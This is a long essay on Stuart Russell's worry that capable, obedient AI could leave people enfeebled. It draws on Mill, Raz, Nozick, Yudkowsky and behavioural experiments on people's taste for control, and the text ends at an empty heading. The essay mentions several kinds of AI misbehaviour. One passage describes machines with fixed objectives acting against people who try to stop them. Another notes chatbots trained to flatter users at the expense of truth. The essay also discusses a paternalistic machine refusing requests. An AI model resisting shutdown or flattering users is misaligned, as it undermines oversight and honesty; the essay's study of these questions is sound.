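# Human autonomy and the risk that capable AI leaves people unable to act for themselves

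## The argument and its terms

Enfeeblement, in discussions of artificial intelligence, means a general loss of human ability and drive through dependence on machines. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, has warned of it in a book, an essay and several interviews since 2019. Unlike most people who worry about AI, he supposes that engineers have succeeded in building machines that understand what people want, do it well, and keep everyone safe and fed. He worries that people would then stop learning, planning and deciding because they no longer had to, and would eventually lose the ability to do so.

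A machine that served people well ought to notice if they were losing the ability to act for themselves, and do something about it. Russell thinks it would try, but that people would not let it. This prediction sets his argument apart from the old complaint that machines make people soft. It is also the part most open to dispute, because it depends on what people will choose.

### The steps

Russell has spread the argument over several texts. Put together, it runs as follows.

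1. In the long run, people prefer not to be enfeebled. They do not want to lean on machines so heavily that they lose their abilities and their autonomy.
2. A well-designed machine has one purpose, which is to satisfy human preferences, so it gives weight to this preference along with the rest.
3. Such a machine will therefore sometimes hold back: it will give less help than it could, so that a person keeps or gains an ability.
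4. Effort is unpleasant and pays off late, and learning what machines already know can look pointless to any one person.
5. People control the machines, so they will override them, whether by instructing them, reconfiguring them, redesigning them or switching to more compliant ones. They will do it a little at a time.
6. Each concession leaves people less able, and with less reason to learn or to teach. The process is hard to reverse, and it ends with machines running everything in safety and comfort while people have lost both the ability and the occasion to act for themselves.

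In a 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell responded to people who had asked him whether machines devoted to human preferences would do away with human autonomy. He said that people do not want to be enfeebled, so a machine that served them properly would leave some things undone. At some point it would tell them to tie their own shoelaces, as parents tell a child. He used the example again that year in Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, where he said that machines that understood human preferences would "presumably" know that nobody wants a future of "idle enfeeblement".

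The shoelace example predates the interviews, and Russell first raised it as a worry. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he described the stage at which a child understands that the parent could tie the laces but is choosing not to. He asked whether humanity should expect to live like that for ever under far superior machines, and suspected not, partly because children cannot switch their parents off. A year later, he was using the parent's refusal as a reply to critics. The example is still uncomfortable, though, and that discomfort is the source of the charge of paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice, without consent, for that person's own good.

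The override also appears in the 2019 book. Russell imagines an objector who says that suitably designed machines would never allow such a decline. He agrees, and concludes that machines "will say no" and that "myopic, lazy humans" may disagree with them. In *If We Succeed*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell (2022) moves this disagreement into the design of the machines. The machines volunteer to stand back, and people, who find exertion tiring, build systems that are "just a little more helpful" than the systems would otherwise wish to be. He calls this slope very slippery but does not argue for his claim that a little more help would lead to a great deal more.

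Russell's texts contain two separate reasons why people would give way. The first is short-sightedness, which economists call present bias. People give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, and so depart from their own earlier plans. Russell calls the second a tragedy of the commons in the 2019 book. Years of hard study may seem pointless to a person when machines already have the knowledge, but if everyone thinks that way, humanity as a whole loses its autonomy. This can happen without anyone being lazy or weak-willed, and each person may even be right about their own case. The distinction affects what could help. Someone who regrets giving in can look for a way to commit himself to his plan, while someone whose own learning changes nothing needs other people to act as well.

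In 2019, Russell's remedy was a cultural movement to turn people's ideals towards autonomy and ability. He compared it to the military ethos of ancient Sparta and admitted that it would mean engineering human preferences on a global scale, perhaps with help from superintelligent machines. But he starts from the premise that people already prefer not to be enfeebled, so it is not obvious why anyone should have to re-engineer their preferences. A charitable reading is that people do have this long-run preference, but it is too weak to override their immediate wish for ease.

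### What people are supposed to prefer

Russell uses "preference" as economists do, to mean a ranking of complete futures, with allowance for risk. A man can want his laces tied this morning and still rank a future in which people can tie their own laces above one in which they cannot. So although it can sound like a contradiction, a machine may serve his preference by refusing his request.

It is hard to see how a machine would learn that people prefer not to be enfeebled. Russell wants machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behaviour, including requests and commands. He calls the mathematical model of this an assistance game. But a person who asks for help every morning for ten years gives the machine a great deal of evidence that he wants help. Russell answers that behaviour reveals preferences imperfectly. Someone who loses at chess did not want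 to lose, so a machine that watches the game has to allow for the limits of human thinking. Observers can recognise a blunder at chess, however, because they know what the players are trying to do. They have no such standard for judging whether a person who accepts help is making a mistake or getting what he wants, and the claim that people prefer not to be enfeebled depends on which it is.

Russell acknowledges that preferences also change. In the 2022 essay he asks whether a machine should help the human of 2022, the human of 2035 or some average of the two, and on Mindscape he called the problem conceptually very difficult. It is especially awkward for human autonomy, because people who grew up among machines that did everything might not want to live any other way. If so, a machine that served only the preferences of living people would have no reason to hold back once those who objected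 had died.

Russell's evidence that people today have this preference is mostly his own impressions. *Ekspertas* (2026), a report from the Lithuanian news site Lrytas, relates that he said at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that resistance to AI was growing among the young. He argued that taking over a person's answering, deciding and planning diminishes that person, and that young people do not want it. He may well be right about the mood, but it is weak evidence of what the same people will do when they have a capable assistant.

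The machine that holds back is also hypothetical. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster (ERR Novaator), Russell complained that companies train present chatbots to please their users, even when this makes them less truthful. He also warned that children who hand their mental work to a machine lose independent ability frighteningly fast, and that a truly useful machine teacher would motivate them and adapt to them instead of just giving answers. If he is right about the chatbots, people currently have no restraint to override, because the products are compliant from the start.

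### Two stories and a cruise ship

Russell takes his picture of the outcome from E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909), which he was already discussing on a podcast with Sam Harris (2016), three years before the book came out. In the story, people live alone in underground cells while a Machine meets their every need. They understand it less and less, until engineering has become ritual. One man, Kuno, sees what is happening but cannot prevent it. The Machine breaks down, and the people who depend on it die.

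The other story is *WALL-E*, a 2008 Pixar film. People have left a rubbish-covered Earth for a giant starship, where robots have waited on them for centuries. They are fat and move around in floating chairs, absorbed in their screens. A small robot brings a living plant aboard, a sign that Earth can support life again, and the captain has to take control of the ship from its autopilot before the passengers can go home. In a talk that GoTranscript transcribed as *Stuart Russell on AI's Future*, Russell called the film a modern version of Forster's story, with everyone "enfeebled and infantilized".

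The cruise-ship phrase comes from the closing pages of *Human Compatible*. Russell writes that civilisation has lasted until now only because each generation taught the next, and that machines able to run it by themselves would remove the practical reason for teaching. People would then become passengers on "a cruise ship run by machines", and the cruise would never end, as in *WALL-E*.

The cruise-ship future differs slightly from *WALL-E*, in which the autopilot defies the captain and the passengers do get off. That film and Forster's story, in which the Machine fails, both get their drama from machinery that goes wrong, whereas nothing goes wrong on the cruise ship. A reader frightened by Forster's ending fears a breakdown, and could reasonably ask for spare parts and trained engineers to prevent one. Russell has to persuade the same reader that the voyage is bad even if it is perfectly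 safe. He plainly believes it is. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, he listed a human race without purpose as a disaster alongside nuclear war and ruinous climate change. In CNN's *The amazing and frightening potential of AI* (2023), he called the loss of "the incentive to learn" another form of catastrophe. His 2022 essay describes a race of lotus eaters, after the people in the *Odyssey* who live on a plant that takes away the wish to go home.

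### Autonomy and its neighbours

Russell uses "autonomy" alongside competence, agency, ability and vigour without saying how they differ. When he hopes for a culture whose adults keep their curiosity and autonomy, he seems to mean a capacity to choose. When he promises that a machine would intervene only to the extent that human autonomy survives, it sounds more like choosing without interference. His shoelaces example is about doing something without help. What he calls the gorilla problem is whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" alongside more intelligent machines, and there the word means the independence of the species.

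Even in ordinary cases, a person can be autonomous in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose a man asks an assistant to plan all his days: when to get up, what to cook, whom to ring, what to read. He is as free as anyone in the sense of choosing without interference, because nobody pressed him into it and he can cancel whenever he likes. But he isn't planning his days unaided. Whether he keeps his capacity to choose is uncertain. In the first week he has all of it, and he may be using it better than before, if he told the assistant that he wanted more time with his daughter and he checks that he gets it. After fifteen years he may have no idea how to fill an empty Saturday, and neither he nor anyone else would know, because the assistant always fills his Saturdays for him.

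If the assistant instead holds back and leaves the man's Saturdays blank, he does more unaided and may keep his capacity to choose, but the assistant hasn't done what he plainly asked. Russell's formula of intervening only to the extent that people keep their autonomy cannot settle whether the assistant should hold back, because the man gains autonomy in one sense and loses it in another.

Autonomy is best understood here as governing one's life by one's own values and reasons. It covers both the capacity to choose and the act of choosing, but it does not require doing everything without help. A woman who can no longer tie her laces, but tells a carer which shoes she wants, governs her life as fully as a neighbour who ties her own. Agency is the power to form aims and bring about results by one's own decisions. Unaided performance is a separate matter. It is how well a person does a task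 once the help is gone, and it has the advantage that researchers can measure it.

Deskilling means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work that would have exercised it. A driver who cannot find her way without satellite navigation has lost one skill, and she may be using the attention she saves to learn another. Enfeeblement is the loss of many abilities and of the drive to use or regain them. Evidence of deskilling is therefore relevant to Russell's argument but falls well short of proving it.

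### Obedient machines

The more familiar fear is that machines will seize power. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, predicted in a 1951 lecture that machines would at some stage take control. Russell traces that danger to fixed objectives. If people give a very capable machine a goal that leaves out something they care about, the machine pursues the goal and acts against anyone who might stop it. He still has this concern. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* (September 2026), he compared people trying to imagine such a loss of control to chimpanzees trying to understand nuclear weapons.

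Enfeeblement can happen even if AI is neither hostile nor mistaken. In the 2022 essay, Russell discusses it only after assuming, for the sake of argument, that researchers have overcome the technical obstacles to beneficial AI. He classes it as misuse, noting that misuse is not confined to evil masterminds. Here the misusers are ordinary people who want a little more help. People on the cruise ship can always switch the machines off but don't, because they could not manage without them, whereas a takeover would presumably involve someone trying to switch the machines off and failing.

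The two dangers can still reinforce each other. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Russell for 80,000 Hours, asked how children who never have to do anything would become sharp enough to work out what they want machines to do. People who couldn't work that out would make poor supervisors. Enfeeblement is also part of a wider process that some researchers now call "gradual disempowerment". CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes AI displacing human labour and replacing human decisions in society's key concerns, while human creativity and thinking decay.

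Russell's argument also requires a machine that is benevolent enough to refuse and obedient enough to give way. He and his colleagues have worked on securing the obedience. One of their results is that a machine uncertain about human preferences has no incentive to prevent people from switching it off, and will in general defer to them. That deference protects against a takeover, but it also makes it easy for people to override the machine's refusals. A machine that never gave way might keep people capable of tying their laces, but it would have taken the decision away from them.

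## Why it might matter that people do things themselves

People usually argue for keeping a skill on the grounds that the machine might fail or that somebody has to check its work. Neither reason applies to Russell's imagined cruise ship, which never breaks down, so he needs to claim that acting for oneself is part of a good life, whatever the results. Philosophers have defended this claim in several ways, which don't all lead to the same conclusion about machines. The practical reasons still count, because no machine is that reliable yet.

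### Insurance and supervision

A skill that people can use unaided protects them if the help they rely on fails, but not everyone needs to have it. The MIT Press Reader's *Everyday Technology Is Becoming a Black Box. Is There a Cost?* recounts how Thomas Thwaites, a designer, tried to make a toaster by himself and was struck by how much everyone relies on everyone else. The article adds that rebuilding a technological society after a disaster would take groups of specialists in working communities. So a society is fairly safe if enough people have each skill and the rest can find them.

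If a skill dies out, clever people can't be counted on to reinvent it when they need it. In a review of Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes explorers stranded in the Arctic. To get drinking water, they had to recognise old sea ice by its colour and texture and melt it over an oil lamp. They couldn't work all this out, although the Inuit had. In Tierra del Fuego, making an arrow took fourteen steps, seven tools and six materials.

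The other practical reason is that machines need supervisors. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a hypothetical security system that flags an unarmed man as a threat. A guard reviews the video, sees no weapon, and takes no action. But a person with the power to intervene may be unable to use it, because he does not understand the system, is too slow, or has fallen into the habit of agreeing with it. Wood and Rebera therefore want practised human judgement alongside such systems. They think nobody can reduce this judgement to rules, and that if anyone could, engineers would probably have built it into the machines already.

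Machines may be able to learn judgement even if nobody can write it down as rules, since they have already learned other such skills from examples, including how to recognise a face. If they did learn it, the case for human supervisors would be much weaker. But somebody would still have to decide whether the machines were good enough, and people with no judgement of their own would decide that badly.

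### Faculties, choices and achievements

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for acting on one's own judgement in *On Liberty* (1859), though he did not use the word "autonomy" there (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Autonomy*). He held that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these faculties, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone who simply follows custom, he argued, gets no practice in using them because they make no choice.

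Mill was worried about conformity, but his argument also applies to an assistant that suggests what to do. He says that planning one's own life takes observation, foresight, the energy to gather materials for a decision, the discernment to make it, and the firmness to keep to it. The assistant that fills a man's Saturdays takes over nearly all of this. Mill also thought it absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before, and asked only that adults work out for themselves which parts of other people's experience fit their own case. A man is still doing that as long as he weighs what the assistant suggests.

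Mill imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, grow corn, try lawsuits and say prayers. He thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the rather stunted people of his day for them. But the people on the cruise ship have not been replaced, so his argument applies to them only if he is right that unused faculties weaken, an empirical claim that needs evidence. Mill admits that a person might follow a good path and stay out of harm without using these faculties at all, but asks what such a person's "comparative worth as a human being" would be. One can believe that using one's faculties is good for a person without accepting that people who use fewer of them are worth less.

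In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz considers autonomy in terms of a person's whole life. As Burra (2016) explains in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, Raz's autonomous person is "part author of his own life". Becoming autonomous requires certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz gives two examples of people who are not autonomous because they lack adequate options. The Man in the Pit can choose only among trivial things, and the Hounded Woman can think only about how to stay alive. An adequate range must include some options with long and pervasive consequences. Together, the options must also let a person use the capacities that humans have an innate drive to use, such as moving about, imagining and occupying the mind.

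A passenger on the cruise ship chooses between dinners and films all day. If none of her choices affects how her life goes, she has the same problem as the Man in the Pit, though she is more comfortable. But she may still choose her friends, marry, quarrel or have children, and she does not lose those choices just because a machine is good at engineering. On Raz's account, whether a cruise is objectionable therefore depends on whether its passengers still have choices that affect how their lives go.

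A person could lose some options to AI even if she used less of it herself. Raz observed that some options depend on other people. Anyone can design buildings, but being an architect requires a society that recognises architects. If nobody needs architects any more, even someone who would have loved being one cannot become one. Technology has always closed off some ways of life and opened others, but Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that an environment that supports autonomy has a conservative side, which conflicts with warmly welcoming technological change.

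Raz also thought that the capacity for autonomy is valuable only because using it is valuable. On this view, an AI that kept training people for decisions they never got to make would preserve little of value. He held, too, that autonomy has value only when it is used to pursue something good. A passenger who freely chose a worthless life would then gain nothing from having chosen it herself. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds this too strong, and it seems odd to say that choosing for herself counts for nothing.

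In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement is a difficult process that competently causes a product. Difficulty is a matter of effort, so tying a shoelace can be an achievement for a four-year-old but not for his mother. Competence requires some understanding of how one's actions bring about the result, so hitting a bullseye by luck doesn't count. The value comes largely from the exercise of will and reason, so an achievement can be valuable even if its product is worth little. For example, a climber who reaches a summit has achieved something even if a railway also goes there.

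On Bradford's theory, a man who asks an AI for a sonnet and gets a good one has achieved almost nothing, because he made little effort and hardly knows how the poem came about. If he spends a month rejecting drafts and rewriting lines until the poem is what he meant, he may well have achieved something. The theory counts against tools that leave a person with nothing difficult to do and nothing to understand, but it gives no special credit for working without tools.

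### The experience machine

A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure and freedom from suffering make a life go well, can reject all of this. To him the cruise is bad only if the passengers are bored or miserable, and good machines would prevent that. The most famous reply is *The Experience Machine*, a passage in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined that neuropsychologists could stimulate a person's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she was actually floating in a tank. He asked whether she would plug in for life.

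Nozick argued that people have reasons not to plug into an experience machine, which would give them any experiences they wanted. He thought people want to do certain things, not only to have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. The University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine* stresses his point that we want some experiences only because we first want to do the actions. In the New Statesman (2025), the philosopher Roger Crisp described the good life, in Nozick's view, as being "in contact with reality". Nozick's 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, lets people program the machine for as little as a day, so reluctance to use it need not come from fear of an irrevocable decision.

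Hedonists answer that the reluctance proves little. Creatures that cared about actually catching fish would have outlived creatures content to feel that they had, so evolution would have made people care about real accomplishment whether or not it mattered in itself. But evolution could also explain why people care about pleasure, and hedonists don't conclude that pleasure is worthless.

A more damaging objection is that people may simply prefer the life they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine that they had been living in an experience machine all along, and whether they would want to leave. Roughly half said they would stay when they were told nothing about their real lives, and a large majority said so when told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail.

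So part of the original reaction was probably attachment to the familiar. But much of the preference for reality remains, since about half of the respondents were willing to give up everyone they knew for a reality they knew nothing about. The Rotman Institute of Philosophy suggests treating this preference as a discount, so that simulated goods have some value but less than real ones. Someone who applied such a discount could value reality highly and still refuse to leave a pleasant illusion for a real life in prison.

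Even if we accept the thought experiment, it doesn't settle Russell's case, because the passengers on the cruise ship are awake, have real friends, look at a real sea, and aren't deceived about anything. A person could consistently refuse the tank and still board the ship.

Nozick went on to imagine something much closer to the ship, a "result machine" that would produce in the real world any result its user would have produced. He was most disturbed that such machines would live people's lives for them. He offered little argument for this beyond the thought that perhaps we want to live our lives ourselves. Russell's objection to the cruise depends on the same thought, and anyone unpersuaded by it will probably not object to the cruise.

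### How much help is too much

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, tried to be more precise about this in Fun Theory, a series of blog posts from December 2008 and January 2009 on what would make a utopia worth living in. In *Free to Optimize*, he imagines an AI whose goal is for someone to end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that the person will earn $999,750 without help, so it gives them $250 and leaves them to earn the rest.

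On one view he made 99.975 per cent of the money, but on another he made no difference, because if he had been going to slack off, the AI would have forecast that and given him the whole million. If x is what he would earn unaided, he ends up with $1,000,000 or x, whichever is larger, so his effort doesn't change his total unless he would earn more than a million. If the AI instead gave everyone a flat $1,000,000, he would end up with $1,000,000 + x, and every dollar he earned would add to his total. The AI would be far more generous, yet it would interfere less with his control over his own life.

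The example separates how much a machine helps from whether it guarantees the outcome, which people confuse when they say that a machine helps "too much". Even a small gift can make a person's choices pointless if it comes with such a guarantee, while a large gift without one can leave them as important as before. This complicates the shoelace example, because a machine that refuses to tie a child's laces, but watches and would step in before he was late for school, still controls the result. Yudkowsky also mentions the danger that people who believe help is coming will stop trying. He rejects hiding the help from them, because people want to steer their lives and not merely believe that they do. He tentatively suggests that a powerful AI should improve the general rules of the world and then leave individuals alone. Gravity works the same way for everyone, so people learn to build aeroplanes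 instead of praying for an exception.

The summary of another post in the series, *[SEQ RERUN] Living By Your Own Strength*, describes hunter-gatherers who strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, and laments that people now depend on tools they could neither make nor understand. It acknowledges that civilisation currently depends on specialists, but expresses hope that a richer future could let people make new strengths part of themselves. One commenter replied that our ancestors already divided work among men, women, children and slaves. Another asked who would really want to make all their own tools when they could buy good ones and get on with their lives. Both are fair objections to the nostalgia, but neither addresses the case of someone who buys the tools and then has nothing left to do.

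Yudkowsky's example of that case is the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels, where people live for about four centuries in health and plenty under the care of superintelligent Minds. In *Amputation of Destiny*, he complains that when citizens want something, they ask a Mind, which provides it instead of telling them to work it out. His main objection is that the Minds have replaced humans as the main characters. Banks wrote that the one desire the Culture could not meet from within was "the urge not to feel useless", which its people satisfy by doing good works among less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky thinks this doesn't solve the problem, because a Mind could do the same good works better and faster. He would either keep such beings from acting alongside humans or change humans' emotional make-up.

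One reader objected that human societies have always produced people who seize power and wreck things, and that the Culture's humans need the Minds to protect them. If so, people may have to accept being overshadowed in order to be safe. Being needed is different from having autonomy. A retired woman may run her own life completely though nobody needs her, and someone a whole hospital depends on may have hardly any choice all day. Yudkowsky is right that many people would miss being needed, but an AI could take that away without reducing their autonomy.

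### Games in place of necessity

Perhaps people could replace the difficulties that machines remove with difficulties they choose. Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer who only wanted the ball in the hole would walk over and put it there. Suits imagined a utopia in which machines supply everything on request. A man who builds a house by hand there is playing a game, because he could have had the house at once. Suits's hero, the Grasshopper, thinks such play is the ideal of existence. But he also foresees that most people could not bear to think they were only playing, and would have to persuade themselves that their work was useful.

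John Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) starts from a fear closer to Russell's, that automation will cut the connection between what people do and what happens in the world. Danaher nonetheless recommends a "virtual utopia", in which people pursue mastery and friendship through games and other activities with little at stake outside them. The skills and friendships would be real, unlike those in an experience machine, but he gives up the hope that humans will be the ones to cure diseases or make the great discoveries.

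Nick Bostrom argues in *Deep Utopia* (2024) that even leisure would lose its practical point in what he calls a solved world, because nobody would have to exercise to stay fit or practise to play the piano. People could still set themselves artificial purposes. They would also keep some purposes that no machine could take over, because other people want a particular person to keep a promise, for example, or honour a dead parent. Bostrom concedes that those who want their lives to matter on a large scale may have to accept less.

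On Bradford's theory, playing a difficult game well is an achievement, which supports these replies. Yudkowsky doubts that games are enough. He complains that the Culture's games, however complicated, have no lasting consequences for the players' lives. In *31 Laws of Fun*, he adds that offering a way round a challenge makes it feel less real, even to someone who refuses the offer. Chess is some evidence against him. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s and any player can look up the best move, yet people still play. But chess players have had the rest of life to go back to. A reader of *High Challenge*, another post in the series, wanted games that take effort, but did not want an AI to do people's living for them. Work that machines could do just as well might seem to offer more than a game, since a waiter would at least bring real people real food, but he too would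 be there only because he liked it.

Taking up difficult activities for their own sake can probably let people exercise their abilities and achieve many things. But it cannot make them needed, and it leaves machines running the world. It also helps only if people choose to do it. Suits, Danaher and Bostrom show that people could live well this way, whereas Russell worries that they will intend to and then fail to follow through.

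### Depending on others

People lose skills all the time and rarely mind. Few city-dwellers can grow their own food or build a shelter, and The Conversation's *Is technology making us dumber or smarter?* points out that they became nurses or programmers with the time this saved. Adam Smith noted in 1776 that specialists produce more and depend more on others. Anyone who objected to every such loss would have to object to civilisation. Those who defend doing things oneself can accept this, because Mill and Raz were concerned with whether people exercise their capacities at all, and a nurse exercises many. Losing a skill is acceptable as long as people get something else to do in its place.

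A deeper objection is that the discussion takes a self-sufficient person as its ideal, and no such person exists. According to Scientific American's *It Is in Our Nature to Be Self-Deficient*, a child among modern hunter-gatherers needs 13 million calories before it can feed itself. Feminist philosophers, including Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who edited *Relational Autonomy* (2000), argue that people become autonomous through their relationships with others and stay autonomous with their support. On this view, whether relying on someone reduces a person's autonomy depends on how the other party behaves. An AI could help people govern their own lives, like a friend who asks "are you sure?", or fail to help, like a friend who agrees with everything they say.

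Ed Roberts, who was paralysed by polio, and other disabled students at Berkeley helped start the independent-living movement in the 1960s and 1970s. They argued that independence means directing the help one gets and has little to do with doing without help. In 1979 Gerben DeJong, an early chronicler of the movement, compared two people. One gets dressed in fifteen minutes with an assistant and goes out to work. The other takes two hours to dress alone and then stays at home. DeJong thought the first was obviously more independent.

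A person can be autonomous without doing everything himself. Suppose a man needs help dressing to get to work on time. A machine that made him dress himself, for the sake of his autonomy, would take away his day's work. This would confuse autonomy with freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* defines freedom as concerning the ability to act, and autonomy as concerning whether the desires that move a person are his own. A woman who needs a carer to put on her shoes, but tells the carer which ones she wants, is still fully autonomous even though she has lost some freedom.

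Russell's worry still applies, though more narrowly, because directing help takes abilities of its own. A person has to know what he wants, explain it, notice when the result is wrong, and get rid of a helper who won't listen. The disability rights movement fought for disabled people to direct their own help because professionals had been directing it for them. A user might welcome an assistant that works out what he wants before he has thought about it, even though it could end up deciding for him as those professionals did.

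### Which lost skills matter

These arguments yield four questions to ask about any skill that a person might hand to a machine.

1. If the help failed or went wrong, would somebody come to harm because too few people could step in?
2. Does the person need the skill in order to direct the help, which includes noticing a bad result and dismissing the helper?
3. Would the result be a different thing, or worth less, if someone else had done it?
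4. Does the skill exercise a capacity that nothing else in the person's life exercises?

If the answer to any of the four questions is yes, losing the skill matters, and it matters more if the person could not easily get it back. If all four answers are no, he can give the skill up. He has to ask the fourth question about everything he has handed over, taken together. If he asked it about one skill at a time, he could give up cooking because he still reads maps, then give up reading maps because he still plans his holidays, and so on until he did nothing himself.

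Most adults can safely lose the ability to do long division. Some engineers must understand the method, but there is no danger of a shortage of them, and plenty of other activities exercise patience and reasoning. People do still need a sense of roughly how large an answer should be. A person who divides 4,812 by 12 and sees 4,010 on the screen should notice that something is wrong, because the answer should be about 400. A child may need to do some division by hand to acquire that sense.

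Whether it matters that people can navigate for themselves depends on the person. The blogger morphenius remarks in *Tools that Enrich Us* that asking people for directions is now mostly useless because their sense of how to get to places has atrophied, yet with their phones they get around better than before. For a city commuter with a charged phone, the gain is worth the loss. For a mountain guide or a ship's officer, the first question alone settles the matter, because the phone may fail where a mistake would kill someone. Someone who rarely leaves a desk may have a reason under the fourth question to find her own way now and then.

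A condolence letter falls under the third question. The widow wants to know that her husband's friend sat down and thought about him. If the friend left the thinking to a machine, the letter doesn't give her that, however well it reads. This is Bostrom's point about purposes that only a particular person can fulfil. The friend can still dictate the letter or have someone correct his spelling, but the memories have to be his, and he has to decide which of them to tell her.

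Judging whom to trust matters for everyone, because help with anything else depends on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* describes an argument that anyone who acts must treat her own judgements about what to do as authoritative, since nobody else can initiate her actions. She can take advice, but taking it is her own act. A patient can ask an AI which surgeon to see, and it may know far more about surgeons than she does, but she has then decided to trust the AI. She could ask a second AI about the first, but that means deciding to trust the second.

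## What people want to do themselves and what they hand over

Russell's argument starts from the claim that in the long run people would rather not be enfeebled. Economists and psychologists have mostly measured narrower wishes. A woman might want to cook because she enjoys it, to choose the menu no matter who cooks, or to look at the finished dinner and know that she made it. A machine that did all the cooking could still let her choose the menu, so it matters whether people care about the activity, the control or the result.

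### Paying to stay in control

Someone who refuses to hand over a decision may just expect to decide better than anyone else would. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) ruled this out by having people value the same options twice. A participant could run a small project herself or let a partner run it, and she stated the least the partner would have to invest in its success for her to hand it over. Her answer implied that, at that level of investment, she valued keeping the decision and giving it up equally. Each option amounted to a gamble with known odds and prizes. The experimenters later offered her the same two gambles, this time with no decision to keep or give up, and asked what each was worth to her.

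A participant who cared only about money would have put the same price on both gambles. Most instead put a higher price on the one they had demanded for giving up the decision, by about a sixth on average, which shows that they had wanted compensation for losing the decision itself.

In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants estimated how likely they were to answer particular quiz questions correctly and how likely a partner was to answer others, then chose whose answer to bet on. People with the same estimates who cared only about expected winnings would have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time. The participants did so 64.9 per cent of the time, and the average participant gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings from the bets to stay in control.

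Individuals differ widely around the average. In an earlier working paper on 108 participants, most of them students, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) reported a smaller gap, of 59.9 against 56.3 per cent. They could work out a consistent price for control for 69 participants. On their stricter count, 45 of these would pay nothing for it, 18 would pay something and 6 would pay to avoid it. When the odds differed by more than 20 percentage points, nearly everyone took the better bet.

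A taste for control may not keep people from handing decisions to very good machines. Someone who will give up a tenth of her winnings to rely on herself has no reason to refuse a machine that is twice as likely to be right. The participants also had to take the quiz whichever way they bet, so they were paying to have their money depend on their own answers rather than for the chance to answer.

People may be willing to hand over a task if they keep a little control over it. *Don't patronize me!*, a paper on the wish for authorship, describes earlier experiments in which people refused algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could influence the prediction slightly. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 people played a cooking game for money with an AI partner, and most chose the version whose behaviour they could adjust. But they also judged that partner more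 predictable and more effective, so they may have chosen it because the controls were useful.

### Things people have made

In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) gave 52 people at an American university a plain black storage box. Some assembled it from the instructions, while the others inspected one that was already assembled. The builders bid an average of 78 cents for the box, and the others bid 48 cents. In a second experiment, people who had folded an origami frog or crane bid 23 cents to keep it. Other people would pay only 5 cents for the same origami, though they bid 27 cents for origami folded by experts.

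People placed extra value on what they made only when the work succeeded. Those who built a small Lego set bid twice as much for it as for their partner's set. When people took their set apart after building it, the difference was small enough to be chance. In the last experiment, builders who finished a storage box bid $1.46 for it, while those who had to stop two steps short bid 59 cents. Mochon, Norton and Ariely's later paper, *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect*, links this extra value to the feeling of competence people get from making something.

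The objects were cheap and the samples small, but a bigger problem is that the experimenters decided who would build. The bids show that people value what they have made, but not whether they would have chosen to make it if offered a finished one.

Norton and his colleagues also recount that when instant cake mixes came out in the 1950s, American housewives resisted them because they made baking too easy. Manufacturers changed the recipe so that the cook had to add an egg, and sales improved, probably for several reasons. If the egg was one of them, people can feel that a cake is theirs after doing very little, so pride in their own work may not be enough to keep them able to bake.

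### Effort

People both avoid effort and value it, a wider puzzle that psychologists call the effort paradox. Offered two tasks for the same reward, people tend to pick the easier one. Louise David, Eliana Vassena and Erik Bijleveld (2024) pooled 170 studies and found that people felt worse the more mental effort a task took. Yet people run marathons and do crosswords without being paid. Norton and his colleagues cite a survey in which people rated their jobs among both the least pleasant and the most rewarding things they did.

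One explanation is that people justify their effort afterwards, which would make the value of effort look rather like self-deception. In a 1959 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, women who went through a severe initiation to join a discussion group liked the group better than women who joined without one. Justification probably doesn't explain everything, because rats and starlings also prefer food that took work to get, and they presumably don't need to justify their effort to themselves. People may also learn, over many years, that hard things tend to be worth doing.

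On any of these accounts, a person deciding whether to write a difficult letter or have a machine write it can already feel the effort, but the satisfaction comes only if they finish it themselves. Present bias, the tendency to give immediate experiences more weight than later ones, would make them more likely to choose the machine. So people could value having done things themselves and still have a machine write each difficult letter.

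### Willing and unaided

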